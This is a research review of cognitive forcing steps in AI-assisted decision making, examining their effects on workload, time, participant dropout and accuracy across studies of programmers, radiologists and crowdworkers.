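The model's results, taken at face value, contradict the paper's main claim. The odds of an accurate judgement with Assumptions were less than half those in the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). For the same two groups, the appendix gives a p-value of 0.33 after correcting for multiple comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with 0.002. Ghosh and colleagues report that Assumptions had the lowest adjusted accuracy, but they describe the model as consistent with the unadjusted results.

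The most likely explanation is that someone coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicts mistakes. The last column of the table shows what the figures would mean in that case, with the original order restored. The task results also suggest backwards coding, because people were less accurate on drafts with errors in the unadjusted data but more accurate on them in the model. In one passage the researchers also interpret an odds ratio below 1 as fewer mistakes, which makes sense only if the model predicts mistakes.

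This is an inference, and the paper doesn't mention any such reversal. It would also mean that people with a higher need for cognition were a little less accurate, which counts slightly against it, although that result was not significant. Assumptions helped people quite a lot compared with the control group if the inference is right, but did harm if the printed figures are right. Readers can't tell which is right without the data, so for now the study is weak evidence that a forcing step can improve judgement without increasing effort.

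### Why the ratings barely moved

The forcing steps may really have taken no extra effort, which is fairly plausible for the writing tasks. The control group reviewed the same drafts and could earn a bonus for good feedback, so its members already had reasons to think. The added questions may have changed what people thought about more than how hard they thought.

This is less plausible for the meals. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often, and it is hard to see how they did that without studying the photographs more closely. Some of them must have worked harder. Either they didn't mind, or the difficulty question didn't measure the extra effort.

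Ratings of the no-AI version suggest that the difficulty question did not measure how much work people did. People rated that version 3.66 for difficulty, while the forcing designs averaged 2.84, with no significant differences among those designs. In the decide-first design, people do all the work of the no-AI version and then read the AI's suggestion, so its rating should have been at least as high if the question measured work. People were probably rating how hard it felt to reach a final answer, and the AI's suggestion makes that feel easier even when it arrives after the work is done.

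The NASA-TLX includes a more direct question about effort, and it can detect large changes in workload. Gong, Bang and Lee, in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals*, combined studies of health workers who used AI. Tools that automatically document a consultation lowered ratings of mental demand by 1.29 standard deviations, a very large effect, but reduced the time spent on documentation by only 0.24 standard deviations. Some of the relief may come from expecting it, since people know when they are using such a tool. AI for reading medical images and supporting clinical decisions had mixed or negative effects on workload. These uses are closer to the kind of advice that forcing steps accompany.

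Adding a forcing question is a much smaller change than taking over a clinician's notes. In the writing study, one task involved 944 words of source material for an essay and a 651-word draft. That was about a thousand words more than the news summary, yet the workload ratings for the two tasks didn't differ significantly. If the ratings didn't reliably reflect a thousand extra words of reading, they were unlikely to reflect one extra question about a plan.

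This seems to be the best explanation for the writing study's results. People noticed differences in how demanding the forcing step was when they rated it on its own, but those differences disappeared when they rated the whole task.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports NASA-TLX workload ratings from groups of senior and junior members, with and without an AI that supplied counterarguments. Counterarguments are not a forcing step, but they give people more to think about, so the ratings offer some sense of the effect sizes to expect. Average mental demand was 3.44 without counterarguments and 3.75 with them. Among senior members, average frustration fell from 2.49 to 2.03. These are raw averages, and either change might be due to chance.

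The difference in mental demand is about a sixth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need more than 500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a forcing step's effect of that size if each person saw only one design. Ghosh and colleagues had about 50 per group, which gives the same chance only for differences of more than half a standard deviation. They would probably have found no significant difference whether the questions were effortless or mildly tiring.

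## How much longer do forced tasks take?

Forcing steps can add a lot of time, even though they barely changed people's workload ratings. In one programming study, students who had to work through an AI's code before using it took roughly 50 to 80% longer than students who could use it straight away. In another study, radiologists who had to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis took about as long as those who saw it from the start, but the study was too small to rule out a large increase.

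### What the clock records

Software usually records completion time by logging when a person opens a task and when they finish it, so the choice of endpoints determines what is counted. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* measured reading time from opening the image to transcribing the findings, for 18,680 chest X-rays that 11 radiologists read in their daily work. This measure would include time spent puzzling over the AI's suggestion, but not a later phone call to a colleague about it.

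Times are usually skewed, because most cases are quick and a few take many times longer. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI cut the readers' median time per case from 6.0 seconds to 3.0 and their mean from 28.0 seconds to 9.5, a saving of 3 seconds by the median or 18.5 by the mean. The median describes a typical case, but estimating how many hours a hundred cases will take requires the mean.

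A forcing step can skew task times in the same way. Suppose a question about the AI's output adds five seconds to nine out of ten decisions, and three minutes to the tenth because the person realises something is wrong. The median rises by about five seconds and the mean by 22.5 seconds.

Some of the longest recorded times are breaks. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, timed 19 veterinary radiologists and dropped the roughly 3% of cases where someone spent more than 15 minutes on one image, assuming that the person had stopped working. But radiologists had told them that complex cases at work take 10 to 20 minutes, so some of the dropped cases may have been hard ones. If 3% of images really took 20 minutes each, including them would raise an average of 190 seconds to about 220. The researchers say their choice of cut-off doesn't affect their findings.

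Researchers may also drop wrong answers. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* to compare times for work of similar quality. In a forcing study, this rule would understate the time that forcing adds. People who quickly accept bad advice are both fast and wrong, and most of them will be in the advice-first group, so dropping their answers makes that group look slower.

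A single total time also mixes thinking with imposed waiting, such as the 30-second wait in the meal experiment. Separate timestamps help distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues split AI-assisted time into writing the prompt, waiting for the model and dealing with its answer, and found that the model took only about three seconds. Fogliato and colleagues recorded how long radiologists spent before and after the AI's findings appeared. A forcing study could also time the forced step and the final decision separately.

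Novelty is harder to correct for. People are slow with an unfamiliar screen, and a one-hour experiment may measure only their slowest work. In *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients*, five readers looked at the same chest X-rays twice and were 10 to 46% faster the second time. They had become familiar with the images, not with a tool, but practice with a forcing step could well save time too. Fogliato and colleagues mention learning effects as a limitation of their study, which had only two sessions. If people get faster at a step over several weeks, researchers can't tell from the logs alone whether they have become good at it or have stopped reading it.

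### Minutes added or tasks left undone

In most experiments, everyone does the same number of tasks, so people take longer when forcing is added. When the session length is fixed, they finish fewer tasks instead. Suppose a task takes ten minutes and the forcing step adds five. Six tasks then take 90 minutes instead of 60, and people with exactly an hour finish four tasks instead of six. "50% longer" and "a third fewer tasks" describe the same slowdown, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

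The two setups also encourage different behaviour. People paid a flat fee for a set number of tasks gain by rushing, and they may rush the forcing step most. People in a fixed session gain nothing by leaving early, but they may skimp on the last few tasks if they run short of time. A time limit on each task cuts off people using slow designs more often than people using fast ones, which makes the difference between the designs look smaller.

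Most professional work is closer to the fixed session. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of breast centres in Norway, a radiologist reads a screening mammogram in 30 to 60 seconds. An extra 30 seconds per mammogram would reduce the number read in a session by a third to a half. The effect on the whole working day would be smaller, since these radiologists have many other duties. The study estimated that even halving the time spent reading screening mammograms would reduce their overall workload only by a low to moderate amount.

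### Why people's own estimates won't do

People misjudge how long they take when they work with AI, so asking them how much time a step adds is easier than timing them but less reliable. Yu and colleagues tested this with 24 simple tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. They asked 401 people to predict how long the tasks would take. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o, while a hidden timer recorded how long they took.

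People working with the AI took about as long overall as people working alone, although people had expected the AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. Predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks done with the AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. The AI significantly sped up three of the 24 tasks, while people had expected it to speed up 18. It made a logic problem almost two minutes slower because its answers were long and hard to follow. People had expected it to save more than two minutes on that problem.

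Lower effort may be part of the explanation. Using the AI reduced people's ratings on a short version of the NASA-TLX by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, even though it saved no time overall. Time and effort ratings were only weakly correlated (r = 0.26), so differences in one account for about 7% of the differences in the other. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake saved effort for saved time. But the people who made the predictions hadn't done the tasks, so if they made this mistake, it must have come from earlier experience with AI.

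These are also forecasts, but people may be no better at estimating time they have just spent. Fogliato and colleagues asked the radiologists afterwards whether the AI had made them faster. Those who had seen its findings at once gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7, and those who had decided first gave 2.5, although the two groups took about the same time. If people judge time partly by effort, they will probably overestimate how long a hard question takes and underestimate how long an easy but slow step takes.

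### Eight ways to receive the same code

Kazemitabaar and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on time, because they compared their seven techniques with a baseline in which students received the AI's code and an explanation immediately. They recruited 82 students from one data structures course and used a short test to form eight groups of 10 or 11 students with similar ability. Every student did a warm-up and four training tasks with one technique, filled in the NASA-TLX, and later wrote two programs without the AI.

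The paper gives averages mainly for the techniques that stood out and shows the rest in charts. In the table below, a range means the technique fell between the quickest forcing technique and the second slowest. A dash means the paper gives no figure in its text.

| Technique | Average time (seconds) | Longer than baseline | Physical demand | Frustration | Times students ran the code afterwards |
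|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 596 | – | 36.4 | 46.7 | 3.9 |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 914 | 53% | – | – | – |
| Trace-and-Predict | 914–1,033 | 53–73% | – | – | 0.6 |
| Verify-and-Review | 914–1,033 | 53–73% | – | 72.7 | 1.0 |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | 914–1,033 | 53–73% | 60.0 | – | 0.3 |
| Explain-Before-Usage | 914–1,033 | 53–73% | – | – | – |
| Guided-Write-Over | 1,033 | 73% | 65.7 | – | – |
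| Solve-Code-Puzzle | 1,055 | 77% | – | – | – |

It is unclear whether these times cover one training task or all four. The researchers advised students to spend at most 15 minutes on a task, but 1,055 seconds is over 17 minutes, so either many students took longer than advised or the figure is the total for all four tasks. The percentages are the same either way.

With groups this small, the exact size of each increase is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Lead-and-Reveal runs from about half a minute to ten minutes of added time. That increase (p = 0.029) is also not significant at the 0.007 threshold the researchers set to account for making seven comparisons. The p-values for the code puzzle and the guided retyping are well below that threshold.

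Workload followed a different pattern from time. The code puzzle was the slowest technique, but it is not listed with a significant increase on any of the six workload subscales. One student called it "mentally exhausting", while another said it was "like playing with puzzles". Verify-and-Review, in which students looked for planted errors, was the most frustrating technique but not one of the two slowest. Guided retyping took almost as long as the puzzle, and the complaint about it was that it was tedious.

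Frustration and physical demand differed significantly across the eight groups. Mental demand, temporal demand and performance didn't, and effort was borderline (p = 0.05). But a study with about ten people per group would usually miss a difference of less than 20 points. Frustration rose by 26 points with Verify-and-Review, and even that increase doesn't meet the stricter threshold. The only workload increase that does is in physical demand for Interactive-Pseudo-Code, where students had to type the program themselves. Researchers who left out physical demand because the work was done on a screen would have missed this increase.

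Some of the checking moved into the forcing step, which partly offset the time that step took. The last column of the table shows that students in the baseline group ran the finished code about four times on average to see whether it worked, while students who had already traced, corrected or written it hardly ran it at all. The researchers timed whole tasks, so the added times should already account for this saving. Timing only the forcing step would overstate the added time.

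But the baseline was probably slower than ordinary use, because the researchers told students to move on once they felt confident that they understood the code. A student with a deadline might copy the code within a minute, and the same forcing step would then multiply the time by much more than 1.8.

### How the preferred technique fared

Kazemitabaar and colleagues judged Lead-and-Reveal the best technique overall. In a second study, 42 students used revised versions of Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict, along with the baseline, in varying order. In the revised Lead-and-Reveal, students described the next step in their own words instead of choosing it from a list. In the revised Trace-and-Predict, they explained the code as well as predicting its values.

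| Technique | Average time (seconds) | Average TLX | Temporal demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 471 | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 857 | 59.6 | 62.9 |
| Trace-and-Predict | 1,251 | 67.1 | 75.2 |

Lead-and-Reveal took 82% longer than the baseline but raised the average TLX score by less than a point. Each student answered about nine questions, so each question added roughly 45 seconds. Trace-and-Predict took more than two and a half times as long as the baseline, and its workload score was significantly higher. Its questions were easier, though: students scored 76% on them, compared with 58% in Lead-and-Reveal. The researchers think Lead-and-Reveal felt less demanding because its questions were part of solving the problem, whereas repeatedly tracing variables taught students little new.

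Another explanation is the wording of the questionnaire. In this study, students rated how demanding it was to understand the AI's code, not to complete the whole task. Lead-and-Reveal explains the code line by line as students answer, so it may have made the code easier to understand while adding work that the rating didn't cover. The paper also reports 30 people instead of 42 for the test of the time differences, without explaining why.

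Students didn't clearly learn more from the extra time. In later tests without AI, they averaged 55% on topics they had practised with Lead-and-Reveal, 58% with the baseline and 64% with Trace-and-Predict, and these differences were not significant. The main advantage the researchers claim for Lead-and-Reveal is that students judged their own ability better. The correlation between students' confidence and their test results was only slightly higher than with the baseline, at 0.26 compared with 0.16. Its p-value of 0.017 fits 84 observations rather than 42 people, which suggests the researchers counted two test results from each student as independent. With one result per student, the p-value would be about 0.10.

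### Radiologists who decide first

In radiology, when the AI is a "second reader", the radiologist reads the scan alone before seeing the AI's findings, which is a decide-first design. When the AI is a "concurrent reader", its findings are available from the start. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster, with only slightly poorer performance. It warns that the data for chest CT are limited and vary between studies, and that many of these studies compared only one task.

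In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, all 19 radiologists read the same 40 X-rays of dogs, with the same AI findings. Eleven saw the findings at once, and eight first had to give a provisional diagnosis. For each image, the radiologists checked a list of 33 possible findings.

The researchers expected deciding first to slow people down substantially, but the mean times for the two groups were 189 and 191 seconds per image, and the medians were 152 and 139. The paper doesn't make clear which figure belongs to which group. The second figure in each pair is probably for the decide-first group, because it has the larger standard error, as we would expect from the smaller group.

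This result is much less precise than it looks. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six minutes. Based on the published standard errors, the true difference in means could be about 80 seconds in either direction, so deciding first might increase the time by 40% or reduce it by as much.

If there really was little difference, one reason may be that the decide-first group hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing its findings, which they often looked at only briefly. The researchers also suggest that the group that saw the AI's findings at once considered them more carefully, which would have taken time. Everyone also had to work through the same long list for every image, so seeing the findings at once saved less work than it would in a task where people can just accept an answer.

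Measured task times may also leave out the time that radiologists and their colleagues spend on second opinions. When radiologists reported findings that the AI hadn't flagged, those who had seen the AI's findings from the start wanted a colleague's opinion on 11% of them, compared with 6% in the decide-first group. Across all findings, though, both groups asked for a second opinion on only about 1%.

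### Estimates from reading with and without help

Studies that compare reading with and without AI offer an indirect estimate. A radiologist who decides before seeing the AI's findings has to do a full reading first. If they are as careful as they would be with no AI at all, the total time is at least that of an unaided reading plus the time to look at the findings.

In the study of 18,680 chest X-rays, radiologists took 14.8 seconds per image during the months when they couldn't see the AI's results and 13.3 seconds when they could. Requiring them to decide before seeing the results would therefore add at least 1.5 seconds per image, or 11%. The added time would be mainly on images in which the AI found nothing abnormal, which took 10.8 seconds with the AI's results and 13.1 without. When the AI flagged something, the times were almost the same. Some of the time saved on images the AI labeled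 normal may come from the inattention that forcing is meant to prevent, because a radiologist who trusts that label may not look as closely.

Time differences can be larger for scans that take longer to read. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, four radiologists in a British lung cancer screening trial read some CT scans alone and others with a radiographer's marks already on them. This is the same arrangement as concurrent reading with an AI, except that a person made the marks. Reading alone took between 0.1 and 3.8 minutes longer per case, depending on the radiologist. The radiologists reported their own times, and all four gave no time for some cases. One gave no time for 29% of the scans read alone.

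But AI doesn't always save reading time. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* combined four studies of CT reading and found no significant difference in reading time with AI. The estimate was a saving of 0.60 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a saving of 2.02 to an increase of 0.82, and results varied widely between studies. Where AI saves no time, withholding it during the first reading adds only the time of the second look.

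The X-ray study in intensive care gives a rough idea of how long a second look can take. After reading the ordinary images, the five readers spent another 26 to 49 seconds, or 38 to 55% of their first reading time, on versions that software had enhanced to make a collapsed lung easier to see. Checking a short list of AI findings would probably take less time than studying a new image.

If a warning appeared only when the radiologist and the AI disagreed, most cases would not need this second look. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme whose "safety net" alerts radiologists when they have judged a mammogram normal but the AI finds it highly suspicious. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations, 30 seconds for those the AI left unclassified and 16 seconds for those it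 marked as normal. These differences don't measure the effect of the alert, because the safety-net cases were probably harder to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't time the group that worked without AI.

The table compares the added times. The first six rows come from experiments that tested a forcing step against immediate access to the AI. The last three rows are the indirect estimates.

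| Study | People | Task | Design and comparison | Added seconds | Added percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues, first study | 82 students in eight groups | Programming | Code puzzle, against immediate code | 459 | 77% |
| Same study | As above | Programming | Guided retyping, against immediate code | 437 | 73% |
| Same study | As above | Programming | Lead-and-Reveal, against immediate code | 318 | 53% |
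| Kazemitabaar and colleagues, second study | 42 students | Programming | Lead-and-Reveal, against immediate code | 387 | 82% |
| Same study | As above | Programming | Trace-and-Predict, against immediate code | 780 | 166% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | X-rays of dogs | Decide-first, against AI at once | About 2 (mean), direction uncertain | About 1% |
| *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* | 11 radiologists | Chest X-rays | No AI, against AI available | 1.5 | 11% |
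| *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* | 4 radiologists | Lung CT | Reading alone, against reading with a radiographer's marks | 6 to 228 | 1 to 44% |
| *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients* | 5 readers | Chest X-rays | Second look at enhanced images, against first reading only | 26 to 49 | 38 to 55% |

The difference between the programmers and the radiologists probably depends on how much work the AI lets people skip. A student who receives finished code can skip writing it and, in practice, much of the reading, so a forcing step adds back some of that work. A radiologist has to examine the image whether or not the AI has marked it, so deciding first mostly changes the order of the work. If so, forcing will add the most time to tasks that people now hand over to AI almost entirely.

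## Does the added cost make people drop out, skip the step or avoid the tool?

In online experiments, people often drop out of demanding conditions at higher rates than easy ones, and some of those who stay find ways around a forcing step. Researchers who test forcing steps report little about who left, so it is hard to tell how common either behavior is. Dropout also weakens the earlier findings on workload, because the people most bothered by a step are the most likely to quit before rating it.

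### What quitting measures and what it distorts

Quitting is a fairly direct measure of how burdensome a task is. Someone who leaves an online study halfway through normally gives up the pay, so they must have thought finishing wasn't worth their time. *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity* (2010) reports a series of experiments with online workers. Quitting was a useful result in one of them because it tested how much work people were willing to do. A forcing study could likewise let people leave whenever they wanted and compare how long each group stayed.

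Quitting also distorts the other measures. Suppose 100 people use an ordinary AI tool and another 100 use one with a forcing question. In each group, 80 patient people catch 50% of the AI's mistakes and 20 impatient people catch 10%, so each group would catch 42% if everyone stayed. The question changes nobody's judgement, but the impatient people quit when they see it. The 80 people left in that group catch 50%, so the question seems to have raised accuracy by eight percentage points.

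The same dropouts also hide some of the added workload. If the question adds 5 points to the workload of patient people and 30 to that of impatient people, who make up a fifth of the group, the average increase is 10. But if all the impatient people drop out, the researchers will measure an increase of only 5. The added time could instead be overestimated, because impatient people are probably fast and losing them makes the forced group look slower.

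Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that dropout was common in online experiments and varied between conditions. In one of their examples, dropout led to the false conclusion that recalling a few happy events takes considerably more effort than recalling many. Presumably, people who struggled to think of many events quit, and those who found it easy stayed to rate the effort. A study of forcing steps could similarly underestimate their workload if the participants who find them hardest quit before rating them.

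In another experiment, one group had to justify their position on gun rights in writing. According to Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, 36% of that group dropped out, while nobody left the control group, which had nothing to write. Because most of those who left opposed gun control, writing a justification appeared to make people favour it. Some forcing steps also ask people to justify a decision in writing.

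Differences in dropout are usually smaller than that. In *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), people solved probability problems, some while doing a second task. Dropout was 3.98% with one task and 7.18% with two, a difference that was not significant. The published figures are consistent with about 8 of 201 people leaving and 13 of 181, which is too few to rule out that the extra mental load nearly doubled dropout.

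### The missing people in the plan-review study

Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to their four groups in rotation, which should have filled the groups evenly. The control group ended with 60 people, Assumptions with 45, WhatIf with 50 and Both with 59. The researchers attribute these "minor differences" to people leaving before the end, but they don't say how many started in each group.

If at least 60 people entered each group, the final sizes imply that the Assumptions group lost at least 15 people, or a quarter. *A Crowdsourcing Approach To Collecting Tutorial Videos* (2016) relies on the same kind of inference, because the researchers could not easily see who had started and given up on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

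The forcing questions may not have caused the dropout, because the Both group had the most questions to answer and lost hardly anyone. The uneven final group sizes could instead come from a technical fault in one version, or from looser assignment than the paper suggests. The paper describes assignment as random in one place and as a rotation in another. If each person's group was drawn independently at random, sizes this uneven would not be unusual (p = 0.40).

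However, the groups also differed in need for cognition, with a p-value of 0.05. Participants answered the need-for-cognition questions before they were assigned to groups, so the difference arose either by chance or because different kinds of people dropped out of different groups. The researchers could check this if they kept the answers of those who dropped out.

To see how much the people who dropped out could matter, suppose everyone judged one flawed draft. In the control group, 30 of 60 people accepted it (50%), and in the Assumptions group, 18 of the 45 who stayed did (40%). These rates are invented because the paper shows overreliance only in a chart. The table shows how the 10-percentage-point difference would change if the 15 who dropped out had stayed.

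| How many of the 15 leavers would have accepted the flawed draft | Overreliance among all 60 | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20 points lower |
| 6, the same rate as those who stayed | 40% | 10 points lower |
| 9 | 45% | 5 points lower |
| 12 | 50% | No difference |
| All 15 | 55% | 5 points higher |

The first and last rows are unlikely, but the third is quite plausible, because people who quit when asked to think may also be more willing to accept a bad draft. There is also sampling error, which would be about 19 points in either direction with groups of 60 and 45.

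### Narrowing the range

Researchers can sometimes narrow the range of possible effects by assuming that a demanding condition may cause people to drop out but never prevents them from doing so. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used this method, known as Lee bounds, to compare groups that each began with 169 people. A comparison group had 155 people finish, and a group that received a briefing on misinformation strategies had 145.

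On that assumption, the comparison group contains ten people who would have quit if they had received the briefing. Nobody knows which ten, so the researchers calculated the effect twice, once without the ten highest scores and once without the ten lowest. The two results give the range of effects that selective dropout could leave possible among people who would have finished either way. Both results had the same direction.

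The method works well there because the dropout rates differed by only six points. In the plan-review example, the researchers would have to remove 15 of the 60 people in the control group. Overreliance in that group would then be between 33% and 67%, so the forcing step could be anywhere from 7 points worse to 27 points better. The assumption is also doubtful for that study, since almost no one dropped out of the group with the most questions.

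### When researchers remove people

Researchers also remove some people from studies, and it matters whether they do so before or after assigning them to groups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people had to pass a writing test before they saw any treatment. A test like this may limit who the results apply to, but it can't favour one group over another. Neither can a practice round that is the same for everyone. But if each group practises with its own design, people who find the forcing step confusing will fail more often, and removing them biases the comparison.

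Buçinca and colleagues removed 49 of the 260 people in the meal experiment after assignment for choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of the questions. The paper doesn't report which designs they had used. This rule excludes people who pick at random but not people who copy the AI, because even the AI's wrong suggestions named an ingredient on the plate. Copying is easiest when the advice is on screen from the start, so the exclusions may have left more careless people in the advice-first groups than in the others, which would make forcing look better than it was.

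The bias from removing people is probably modest, because each person used two designs and removing someone took data from both. The people removed also had an accuracy of zero, which suggests that they weren't following even the AI's correct advice.

### What a good report would contain

*A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* says that practitioners have mostly ignored dropout. The forcing studies also neglect it. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how many people quit midway, and Ghosh and colleagues report only the final group sizes.

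A good report would state, for each group, how many people were assigned, reached the forcing step, finished, and were removed by the researchers, with the reasons. It would also separate people who chose to leave from those whose software failed. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations with AI about conspiracy theories, does this. In its second experiment, 8 of the 26 people who left had received no AI message because of a technical failure. When everyone with such a failure was excluded, dropout was still 3.7% in the main treatment and about 1% in the other two groups, so technical failures didn't fully explain the dropout.

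Studies of cognitive forcing should also compare the people who dropped out with those who stayed. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that age, education, AI use and several other traits didn't predict who left, and no group lost more than 4.24% of its members. In a forcing study, need for cognition would be a more useful trait to check. These comparisons aren't always possible. In the misinformation study, 86 of the 91 people who dropped out withdrew in a way that hid their demographic details.

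Finally, researchers can fill in the missing results and check whether their conclusions still hold. In the political persuasion study, the researchers filled in each missing attitude with the one the person had reported before the treatment, which assumes the treatment had no effect on them. Ghosh and colleagues could do something similar for people who left at the forcing step, because everyone judged the draft's readiness just before that step.

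Keeping people from leaving is better still. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout with two short instructions, one of which told people how important it was not to quit midway. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) recommends starting with a phase that is identical for everyone, so that people have invested time in the study before the conditions diverge. For example, everyone could review two drafts without a forcing step and then be told that they will lose their pay if they leave. This would make the accuracy comparison fairer, but it would also hide how much the forcing step makes people want to quit. Measuring both accuracy and dropout properly would probably take two studies, one that gives people strong reasons to stay and another that makes leaving easy.

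### Getting past the step

People who can't easily leave may complete the step without the thinking it is meant to prompt. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people each write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, one without AI, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with chatbots that put an obstacle in every exchange.

| Design | What the user has to do | How some people adapted |
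|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Write a prompt of at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | Padded the prompt |
| User Echo | Write a tentative answer before the chatbot replies | Gave their own ideas, then asked the chatbot to write them up |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | Asked for shorter replies |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the reply for 15 seconds at a time | Asked for single sentences, or wrote without the AI |
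| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | Split the task into many small requests |
| Elenchus | Answer questions, because the chatbot gives no answers | Worked out more of the argument themselves |

User Echo is close to decide-first, while Hold Reveal mostly takes physical effort. Some people adapted in ways a designer would hope for, such as contributing their own ideas earlier, but others adapted in ways that defeated the purpose. With Think Multiplier, one person added long strings of repeated letters to their prompts, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Both got around Chen and Gero's check for padding, which blocked prompts that repeated a sentence more than three times.

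In a log that records only whether people completed the step, both of them would appear to have complied. They still bore part of the burden, because padding a prompt takes time, but they did little of the intended thinking. Chen and Gero don't report how common such tricks were. Preventing them can also make a design more burdensome. Hold Reveal keeps both hands busy so that people can't easily copy the text, and one person complained that this also stopped them from scrolling properly.

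All six designs raised workload ratings significantly compared with the ordinary chatbot, unlike the forcing steps in the meal and plan-review experiments. One likely reason is that each participant tried every design and could compare them. The obstacles were also hard to overlook because they came up in every exchange. Frustration rose more than three times as much with Think Multiplier as with User Echo. One participant objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

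Writing a paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. All six designs were slower on average than writing without AI. People also felt the most ownership of the paragraphs they wrote alone and remembered them best. It was therefore reasonable to abandon the tool for such a short task, and one person said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself". But the study didn't rate the quality of the paragraphs, so the AI may have improved them enough to justify some of the extra time.

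All 24 people finished the study, but they had agreed to a recorded session of about an hour and received a $30 gift card, so this is weak evidence about whether they would put up with these designs at work.

The plan-review study has some evidence that people engage willingly with a forcing step. People in the Assumptions group had to answer a question about only one step of the AI's plan, but on average they answered questions about several. This suggests they weren't rushing, although the data come only from the 45 people who stayed. The number of answers also doesn't show how much thought went into each one.

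### Would people choose a tool with forcing?

Ghosh and colleagues asked their 12 interviewees which version they would want in everyday AI tools. Five chose Assumptions, three chose WhatIf, two wanted both and two wanted neither. One of the last two said the Assumptions question could still help when they were less certain. Ten of the 12 wanted at least one version, which is encouraging, but the interviewees were talking to a researcher about a tool they had just tried, and they had no deadline to meet.

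Buçinca and colleagues warn that people may resist systems with forcing steps, although forcing didn't significantly lower participants' average rating of their willingness to use the system in the meal experiment. But the ratings didn't commit anyone to using the system, and nobody in the experiment could switch to a version without the delay. A better test would give people both versions for several weeks and record which one they opened.

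When Chen and Gero asked people to design their own chatbot, many wanted to turn the obstacles on and off themselves. One participant thought that being questioned by the chatbot was useful for studying but should be optional for writing. Making the obstacles optional would avoid much of the irritation, but people who trust the AI too much see little reason to question it, so those who most need a forcing step may be the least likely to turn it on.

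## Does the extra time buy better decisions?

Forcing steps can stop people from copying some of the AI's mistakes, but researchers have found little evidence that they lead to more right answers overall. In the most direct test, people who decided before seeing the AI's advice scored about the same as people who saw it from the start. When they also worked against a timer, deciding first took a third longer per decision.

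### Accuracy and time on one plot

An accuracy-time plot shows each design as a point, with average time per decision on the horizontal axis and average accuracy on the vertical axis. The best position is the top left corner, where people are fast and accurate. One design *dominates* another when it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

The second programming study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues gives an example, with later test scores in place of accuracy. Students who received the AI's code immediately took 471 seconds on average and scored 58%. Students using Lead-and-Reveal took 857 seconds and scored 55%, so immediate code was better on both averages. Students using Trace-and-Predict took 1,251 seconds and scored 64%, so a teacher choosing between it and immediate code would have to decide whether six percentage points are worth 13 more minutes.

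Those test scores didn't differ significantly, which is a common problem with such plots. When one design clearly takes longer and may be slightly more accurate, more data could show that the faster one is at least as accurate, so the apparent tradeoff may not exist.

### Prescribing medicine for aliens

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) used these plots to compare decide-first with advice-first. Participants played a doctor treating sick aliens. For each alien, they saw its symptoms and a set of rules for choosing one medicine.

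For example, one alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and tranquilizers suit an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Choosing tranquilizers earns a full point because they account for four of the five symptoms, the most of any medicine. Vitamins also fit the rules but account for only three, so choosing them earns half a point, and choosing any other medicine earns none.

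The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so someone who copied every recommendation would score 0.70 on average. They counted it as overreliance whenever a person gave the same wrong or second-best answer as the AI.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without on-screen timers. In the second, 316 people worked a single 20-minute shift, either with or without timers. One timer counted down the shift, and another showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien.

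| Experiment | Timers | Design | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | No AI | 0.58 | 63 | – |
| First | No | Advice-first | 0.74 | 48 | 51% |
| First | No | Decide-first | 0.75 | 65 | 37% |
| First | Yes | No AI | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| First | Yes | Advice-first | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| First | Yes | Decide-first | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |
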